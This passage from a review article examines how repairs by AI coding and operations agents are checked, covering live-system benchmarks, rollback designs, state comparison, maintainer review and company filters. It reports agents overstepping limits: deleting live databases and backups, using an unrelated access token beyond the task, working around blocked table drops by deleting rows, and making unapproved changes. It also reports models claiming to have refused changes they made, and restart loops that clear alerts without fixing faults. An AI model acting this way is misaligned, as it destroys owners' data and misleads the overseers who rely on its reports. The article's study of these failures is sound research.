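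The loop could make part of this decision without the model by running a reproduction test before asking for a patch. If the test passes on the current code, the bug may be gone, and the loop can send the report to a person. But the test would have to cover more than the example in the report, since a partial fix often handles only that example.

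## Repairing live systems: checks on the state of the environment

Many repairs change no code. When an online service fails, an engineer or an agent may restart part of it, correct a setting, move work to another machine or restore data from a backup. A bad code patch can fail its tests in a separate copy without harming anyone, but an agent repairing a live system often tries fixes on the system that customers are using.

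### What the checks look at

The checks for repairs to live systems are mostly environment predicates, such as "all services respond" or "fewer than 1% of requests fail". A repair loop evaluates them before and after the agent acts. A predicate that must change from false to true works like a reproduction test, and one that must stay true works like a regression test.

A running system keeps changing, so the result also depends on when the loop checks it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set up a database fault that an outside process reintroduced about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write had succeeded in the gap before the fault returned.

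Checking that the alert has cleared is one of the weakest checks in common use. An alert usually depends on one measurement crossing a threshold, so it can clear without the fault being fixed, either because a restart has hidden the fault for a while or because the agent has switched off the failing feature.

The claim that the system is healthy is stronger because it covers many measurements, but it leaves out whatever nobody measures. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, list failures that can leave a service running and apparently healthy. The system may have repeated an action in the outside world, applied only part of a change, or entered a fallback mode that quietly relaxes its policies. A repair loop has to compare the system with its earlier state to establish that nothing else changed.

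### How benchmarks decide that an incident is over

Benchmarks for operations agents deploy an application, inject a fault and let the agent repair it. Most use Kubernetes, a platform that runs applications in small units called pods. According to Fu and colleagues, AIOpsLab (2025) counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench (2025) does so if the alert clears.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that simply restarting pods in a loop clears the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. Their own benchmark has 90 problems. To count a problem as resolved, it requires that the fault is gone and the system has recovered, judged partly by whether users' requests succeed. The agents they tested, running on models from early 2026, resolved between 40.4% and 78.5% of the problems.

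When agents misdiagnosed the fault, they still resolved the problem in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent. The fault may come back after such a repair. This is less worrying than a code fix that treats only the symptom, because restoring service quickly is often the right priority and someone can look for the cause later.

Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks but much stricter checks. After the agent stops, the outcome gate measures errors, delays and throughput for three minutes under fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data is intact.

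Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials, and the models' average pass rates ranged from 26% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The service recovered in 2,129 trials, but 990 of those repairs (47%) failed the safety gate. With the outcome gate alone, the overall success rate would have been 71% instead of 38%.

Not all of the 990 repairs did harm, since many simply didn't last. But in 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit, and 261 of those changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. (The paper's totals for failures differ slightly between tables, so these counts are approximate.)

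Some agents completed a repair and then spoiled it. In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, yet 672 of them failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered when the agent stopped. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety condition, for example by fixing a limit on database connections and then raising it too far.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between restoring a service and completing the repair. Across 12 tasks and 18 combinations of agent and model, repairs passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of checks on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks.

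A few agents in that study did serious damage. One deleted live data from a machine in a Cassandra cluster, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Others repaired the trust between servers but left another server unreachable. Diagnosis could also destroy data. With 13 of the 18 combinations, at least one attempt opened a damaged SQLite database before saving its log of recent changes. Opening the database first can erase the information needed to recover those changes.

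People still seem to be much better at safe repair, at least for databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a set of 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases, of which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% and the best automated system 17.9%.

### STRATUS: keep the change or undo it

An agent can also limit the damage from a bad repair by undoing it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a repair system around this idea. It gives each state of the system a severity score:

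severity = w₁ · (active alerts) + w₂ · (broken service guarantees) + w₃ · (unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. A repair then goes through these steps:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other STRATUS agent can change the system, and records the current state.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again.
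4. If the severity is no higher than before the plan, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest, until the system is back in the recorded state.
5. If the problem remains, the repair agent can try another plan, up to nine more times.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with these numbers:

| Plan | Severity before | During the plan | At the end | Result |
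|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a service | 15 | 22 | 11 | Kept |
| Upgrade to a faulty version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

STRATUS keeps a plan only if the severity is no higher afterward than before, and undoing a plan returns the system to its state before the plan. Between plans, the severity therefore never exceeds its initial value. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

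The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that each plan has a limited length. It also assumes that the system does not change while agents are only reading from it, but customers and engineers keep changing a live system. A burst of traffic during a good repair could raise the severity and cause STRATUS to undo it, and a drop in traffic could make a bad repair look harmless.

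The guarantee also doesn't apply while a plan is running. In the table's last row, users would experience severities of 24 and 30 before the undo finished.

Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. Kubernetes makes it easier because it stores a description of the intended configuration and adjusts the system to match, so STRATUS can undo a change by restoring the old description. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands and that undo is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

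With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, compared with 6 for the next best agent. It solved only 2 when it couldn't retry, and 3 when it retried without first undoing the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference is large, and a second repair is plausibly harder when the first has left the system in a worse state.

STRATUS also solved 9 of ITBench's 18 problems, but this is much weaker evidence. In eight problems it relied on restarting pods, which worked because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the restarted pods and so didn't put the fault back. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not help with a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting.

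With a newer model, the advantage in success rate is less clear. In SREGym, STRATUS and Claude Code both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and STRATUS resolved 78.5% of the problems to Claude Code's 75.6%. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, STRATUS resolved only 61.1%, while Claude Code resolved 76.3%. These figures don't measure how much damage the failed repairs did, which is where undo should help most.

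*AOI* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. In AOI, the agent that plans can't run commands, and the agent that changes the system can run only commands on an approved list. There is little evidence from production for either approach. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

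### A full disk: an invented example

The severity score leaves out any harm that causes no alert, broken guarantee or unhealthy machine. Because the score is a sum, improvements can also offset the harm it does count. With equal weights, a plan that clears three alerts and takes down two healthy machines lowers the severity by one, so STRATUS would keep it.

Suppose a shop's database server has run out of disk space and can't record new orders. An agent frees 60 GB by deleting audit logs, which record who viewed or changed customers' data.

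| Predicate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is less than 80% full | False | True |
| The database accepts new orders | False | True |
| Fewer than 1% of requests fail | False | True |
| No alerts are active | False | True |
| All machines respond | True | True |

Every predicate is now true, and the severity has fallen to zero. A restart wouldn't reveal a problem either, because no service reads old audit logs. The shop may discover the loss only months later, when it has to investigate a data breach.

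STRATUS might prevent this by moving the logs to a backup volume, if it recognised the command as a deletion. But the agent could instead shorten how long the database keeps its logs, which looks like an ordinary settings change. In an experiment in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), an agent shortened a retention period and the database immediately deleted older orders.

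Kaya and colleagues also gave agents almost the same task as in the invented example, telling them that the disk was 95% full and asking them to reduce usage. In 324 trials with default permissions, agents destroyed protected records in a backup table 72 times and in the audit log 53 times. The agents used small open models, so these rates probably overstate how often a leading model would do this.

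### Comparing the whole state

A loop can catch the missing logs by recording the system's state before and after the repair and listing every difference. The repair passes if the list includes every change it had to make and no change it wasn't allowed to make.

In the invented example, R is a disk with enough free space. P might allow the agent to delete temporary files and old debugging output. The deleted audit logs are in D but not in P, so the repair fails even though every health predicate is true.

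*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this rule to agents that use copies of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its software compares all the database tables from before and after a task, and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. The agent fails if the comparison finds any change that the task's author didn't specify, except in fields that the author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a similar check that compares the final state with a correct one, which also exposes duplicate records.

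This method compares one system at two moments, whereas differential execution runs two versions of a program on the same inputs. It can reveal damage to data that no test reads, but someone has to write down P. According to *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), that means specifying which objects the agent may edit, which fields it may change, and whether it may send notifications. A benchmark's author can decide all this in advance, but an engineer responding to a new incident usually can't. A practical compromise might be to list what must never change, such as audit logs, backups and access rights.

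Customers' activity also creates differences in a live system, so the comparison is easiest in a rehearsal on a copy, or for records that nobody should be changing.

One clean rehearsal is weak evidence that an agent won't do damage, though. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared database states across 2,128 runs with nine models. In the main development set, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes caused damage, but on average 80% of a combination's runs were clean. If an agent does damage in one run out of five, testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

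Khurdi's results also show why a loop shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. Models from one family made a change that needed a review board's approval, then said they had refused to make it. A grader that read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

### Two incidents on live systems

In December 2025, a service that lets Amazon Web Services customers examine their costs was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening.

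Amazon disputes this account and blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

Both accounts could be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic repair, and the access controls may have wrongly allowed it. Deleting and recreating an environment can leave every service healthy, so a check made only at the end would miss the hours of downtime in between.

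The other incident, which Kaya and colleagues summarise, happened at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent was working on a test system when its login details didn't match. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that gave it far more access than the task required. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held both the company's live database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups.

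Checks on the test system's health would not have revealed this damage, because it was in a different system. Even a whole-state comparison would have missed the damage unless it covered everything the token gave access to.

### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

The last check often happens during release. In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small share of its machines or users, watches the error rates, and gradually extends it to the rest. With automatic rollback, the system restores the previous version as soon as a measurement gets worse. These measures limit the harm from crashes and slowdowns that earlier tests missed, since only a few users experience them.

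However, rollback depends on the same kind of predicates as the earlier checks, so it won't respond to harm that nobody measures. A repair that deletes audit logs, for example, would pass on every machine if no check covers the logs. A staged rollout also limits damage only if the stages are separate. If all the machines share one database, the first machine to receive the change can corrupt the data for all of them. Some repairs, such as deleting an environment, can't be tried on a small scale first.

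Rolling back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. If a faulty version miscalculates refunds for an hour, rollback stops further mistakes, but the wrong amounts remain in the database and some customers have already been paid. Khurdi treats deletions and outgoing messages as irreversible because the agent's tools can't undo them. It also treats skipped approvals as irreversible, because resetting a record afterwards doesn't supply the missing permission.

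Whether deleted data can be recovered depends on the database and its settings. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, agents working on databases with default settings permanently destroyed protected records in about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. They did so in none of the 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. The test setup had removed MySQL's change log, which can help rebuild lost data, so fewer of the MySQL losses might have been permanent on a real server. On ClickHouse, users can restore a dropped table, but by default only for eight minutes.

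When the researchers set up proper backups for four databases and used scripts to make the mistakes, they recovered all the protected records. But they made no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. A company that restores a busy database may have to work out which orders and payments made after the backup to keep. Security problems can also remain after the data is restored. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that the mistake had created was still there.

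Narrower permissions prevent some of these losses, but agents can work around them. When the database blocked agents from dropping or truncating a table in the full-disk task, they deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

Backups are safest where the agent can't reach them. In February 2026, a coding agent working on a migration for the education site DataTalks.Club deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The site recovered its data a day later only because Amazon's support team had another copy. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying deletions, which gives the owner time to cancel one if someone notices it.

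## What maintainers and companies report about fixes that passed

Most code fixes reach users only after a person agrees to merge them into the project. That person may notice a fault that the tests missed, but may also reject a working patch, for example because it is hard to read or someone else has already fixed the bug. Merge records therefore measure acceptance rather than correctness, but they are the best evidence of what happens to AI patches in normal use.

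### Patches that passed SWE-bench, judged by maintainers

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They couldn't run the tests, but they knew the patches had passed an automatic check. METR also told them not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents.

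Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under the benchmark's own grading, or 35 points lower without the correction.

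The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to refuse a good AI patch as a good human one. They may also have recognised some of the merged fixes, in which case the 68% is too high and the correction somewhat understates the models' performance.

Maintainers chose a main reason for each refusal. These included not properly fixing the issue, breaking other code, and poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions. The main reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't properly fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

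The share that maintainers refused therefore doesn't measure how often the tests accept wrong fixes. Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate of 11% to 31% is a better guide to wrong behaviour on this benchmark. Still, style probably doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also tried accepting any patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human fixes met. The models' scores were still about half of what the tests suggested.

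The tests rarely rejected a good patch. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that its model had repeatedly failed.

The size of the gap may depend on who reviews the fixes. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, and 43 points for pytest, which had one. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

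### A benchmark built on maintainers' standards

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed one. Such a patch scores zero, and any other patch scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

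Some of the criteria limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. Another requires any test the agent writes to fail on the original code, a check Xu and Wu found agents skipping. A model can also adapt the tests to fit the patch, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function name or the wording of an error message.

One task asked for a new function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings will go to a different place from the rest. The maintainer made this a blocker, though no test of the program's present behaviour could detect it.

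Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, security patches and 43% more blockers. Some blockers check for thoroughness. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent has to fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%.

These scores differ from the share of patches a maintainer would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score, so it is at least 45% of attempts for Opus 5.5. The result isn't comparable with METR's, because these tasks are harder and include new features as well as fixes. When Cognition launched the first version, it said it didn't plan to publish the tasks, so outsiders can't easily check the criteria.

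### Meta's fixes for failing tests

Company records cover patches for bugs that someone needed to fix. Maddila and colleagues followed Meta's repair agent from February to April 2025. The agent published a fix only if the broken test passed, a model judge approved the patch, and continuous integration found no problem.

| Stage | Fixes | Share of published fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Published for review | 1,589 | 100% |
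| Reviewed by an engineer | 1,285 | 81% |
| Merged | 405 | 25% |

Engineers merged 31.5% of the fixes they reviewed. The table leaves out every patch that failed a check before publication.

The judge probably contributed little. In an earlier trial, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 57 (23%) acceptable. The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the acceptable ones. Of the 161 patches left, still only 46 (29%) were acceptable.

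Engineers rejected many patches for reasons that had little to do with their quality. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 of the engineers' comments by theme, and 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only now and then. In response, Meta began rerunning each test before the agent starts work and checking whether a person has already proposed a fix.

Another 11 comments were about patches that made sense on their own but not in Meta's live systems. One patch would have removed a setting that a running program still used. The agent's checks covered the code and its tests, but evidently not the program's setup in production.

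Engineers also merged some fixes they knew were incomplete, because the fixes still improved the code. They used other, partly correct patches as starting points for their own. The 25% therefore includes some incomplete fixes and leaves out some good patches that arrived too late.

### Google's filters: which bugs to try, which patches to show

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested two filters at Google meant to save reviewers' time by showing them fewer bad patches. The first, abstention, runs before the repair agent starts. A model reads the bug report, but not the code, and estimates the agent's chance of success. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt a fix.

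The second filter, patch validation, works on the finished patch:

1. It builds the program and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a reproduction test, it runs that test instead.
2. It discards the patch if the last test the agent ran had failed.
3. A model reads the bug report and the original code, and writes a description of what a correct fix should do.
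4. A second call to the model compares the patch with that description and decides whether the bug is fixed. If the answer is yes, it also gets a confidence score.

The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 174 bugs that Google employees had reported. They counted a patch as successful if it passed a reproduction test that neither the agent nor the filters had access to.

| Filters | Bugs left | Average success rate of the remaining patches |
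|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention, and the model judges the bug fixed | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, and confidence in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, and confidence in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

In the earlier formula, abstaining on hard bugs raises c, the share of candidates that are correct. Validation affects t, the chance that a correct patch passes, and e, the chance that an incorrect patch passes.

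Both filters discard many good fixes. If engineers read one patch per bug, they would find about 20 successful fixes among 174 patches with no filter, and about 6 among 12 with the strictest filtering. The agent had fixed 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but abstention alone ruled out about 30 of those. Given enough attempts, the agent could have fixed most of the bugs lost to abstention, but engineers would have had to find the good patches among many bad ones.

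The judge approved 28% of the unsuccessful patches when it had a description of a correct fix, and 64% when it read a log of the agent's work without that description. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch easily sways a model toward approving it. This could explain why abstention, which doesn't involve looking at a patch, still improves the results.

The strictest filter also passed a patch with a side effect. According to a bug report, numbers should have appeared without a decimal point in one situation. The developers made this an option and changed only the relevant calls. The agent instead changed a shared constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere. The judge approved the patch because the model's description named the right function but didn't limit where the change should apply.

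An agent was also tested in a live deployment on null-pointer crashes, which happen when a program tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The agent made up to five attempts per bug, the system chose one of the patches that passed validation by majority vote, and a code owner decided whether to accept it. Cambronero and colleagues later used the patches for 198 of these bugs to compare filters. When the only filter was passing the build and regression tests, an average of 38% of patches were acceptable to a code owner or, if no owner had seen the patch, to the researchers. Keeping only the 10% of patches with the highest confidence raised this to 62%.

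A third set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers, each with a reproduction test. The researchers compared the patches that passed these tests with the developers' fixes and found that, on average, only half were equivalent. Validation did not help with data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordination. Adding a lock stops the race and looks like a good fix, but a developer may reject it if it makes other parts of the program wait too long.

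Abstention is harder when the bug report is false. The company JFrog analysed six SQLite security advisories from a collection it believes a language model wrote, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa. One advisory described a patch to a file that hadn't changed between the two versions concerned. Google's filter favours long reports that mention many names from the code, so it might well accept a detailed report of a bug that doesn't exist. Running a reproduction test first would be a better defence.

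### Fixes offered to open-source projects

Outside of companies, the people who run a repair tool usually can't merge its patches themselves. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) describes a system that repairs projects whose fuzzing programs no longer build in OSS-Fuzz. It reads the build log, writes a repair and checks that the build succeeds. Between November 2025 and September 2026, maintainers merged 29 of its repairs in 28 projects. Ten changed the projects' own code, and 19 changed the files that connect a project to OSS-Fuzz. Three of the build failures had lasted more than a year.

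A successful build is a good reproduction test for a build failure, but it doesn't show that the fuzzer still exercises as much of the program as before. A repair that left out part of the code could also build.

Vulnerability fixes tend to involve more human work. *OSS-CRS* (2026) used Atlantis, the AIxCC winner, to write patches for new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and people reviewed every patch before sending it. Of the first 10 findings, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six. They may not have used the generated patches for the three they fixed.

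In the first week of Patch the Planet, engineers from Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to find bugs in 19 projects, checked the findings themselves, and prepared fixes with the maintainers. They opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers had merged 37 by the time the company published its results. This 58% isn't a success rate for AI repair, because experts had selected and checked the work, many of the other requests were still open, and some of the 64 added tests, security scanning or new features. When the engineers privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours.

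Trail of Bits concluded that finding bugs now takes less work than confirming that they are real, judging how serious they are, writing patches that maintainers will accept, and coordinating disclosure.

Project Glasswing may illustrate the same problem. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to let companies use its Mythos model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that Anthropic's progress report listed many vulnerabilities but almost none had a patch. He found this strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Slow verification and patching could explain the gap, and so could a large number of unimportant findings, but outsiders can't tell which without the details.

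GitHub and Microsoft concentrated on filtering. InfoQ (2026) describes Microsoft's MDASH as a system of coordinated agents that validates its findings and generates proofs automatically. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) report on a pilot that turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This reduction measures how much work the filtering spared maintainers, not how many vulnerabilities anyone fixed.

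### How much review is worth doing

People who work on these systems disagree about how much human review can be reduced. Some think checks that run the program can do most of the reviewing, leaving a person to look over the result quickly. Cambronero and colleagues present their filters as a practical way to use repair agents at industrial scale. Google's Chrome team already works at that scale. According to AppSec Santa, the team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. One agent proposes patches, another picks the best, others write tests, and a developer reviews the result. A strong argument for this approach is that users remain exposed to known vulnerabilities while patches wait for review. Some fixes also need little thought, and Meta's engineers approved a number of them with a brief comment.

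Mierczuk and colleagues took the opposite position in the FLAWED study, arguing that judging a complex patch takes at least as much understanding as writing one. Meta's records offer some support for this. Several engineers wrote that they didn't know the code well enough to review a patch, and some patches waited in a queue that nobody reviewed. The decimal-point patch at Google changes only one word, but a reviewer has to know where the program uses that constant to see what is wrong with the patch.

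A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an engineer needs w hours to write a fix and r hours to review an AI patch, and a share p of the patches are acceptable. An engineer who reviews the patch first spends r hours, and then another w hours if the patch is bad. The average is r + (1 − p)·w, so the patch saves time only if

r < p·w

At Meta's rate of 31.5%, reviewing a fix has to take less than about a third as long as writing one for an agent to save time. For Google's employee-reported bugs, reviewing has to take less than 11% of the writing time without filters, or 53% with the strictest ones. If Mierczuk and colleagues are right that reviewing a fix for a complex bug takes at least as long as writing one, no success rate is high enough to save time on those bugs. For a null-pointer crash with a clear stack trace, reviewing may take only a few minutes, and even a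 fairly unreliable agent could save time.

The calculation understates the agents' value in one way, because a wrong patch can still show an engineer where the fault is. It also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. A quicker review makes r smaller but is likely to let more wrong patches through, and the formula doesn't count the time someone later spends on them. To include that time, a company would need to know how often merged patches turn out to be wrong.

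### What happens after the merge

Figures on how AI-written fixes perform after passing tests are scarce. The newsletter AppSec Santa points out that the Chrome team's account of its 1,072 fixes omits the number that developers later reversed, the number of regressions, and how often the second agent rejected the first one's work. AppSec Santa also looked for a published revert rate for AI-written security fixes from any company or researcher, found none, and asked readers to send one. The missing figures don't suggest that Chrome's fixes were bad.

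The figures that companies publish tend to measure acceptance or effort. GitHub claims that its automatic fixes, with little or no editing, resolve more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities found, but a developer can accept a wrong fix without editing it. After a merge, Meta's system checks that the original test passes on the main branch and then closes the task, which confirms only that the reported failure is gone.

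Merged code can be wrong even when people wrote it. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Some of the differences may be about scope or style, but Cognition's reviews often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly. In one project, an agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

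A revert rate would be useful but would understate the problem, since developers can reverse only the mistakes they notice. Most of the regressions that Pradel's tool found in merged Python changes were still in the code when Pradel checked. To compare AI-written fixes fairly with human ones, companies would have to label the AI-written fixes, follow both kinds for the same length of time, and test a sample of each for unreported faults.

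Unmerged patches are also worth studying. Meta's engineers reviewed but didn't merge 880 fixes, and another 304 never got a review. Some of those patches were probably correct. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether stricter checks would mostly remove bad patches or good ones that engineers had no time to read.
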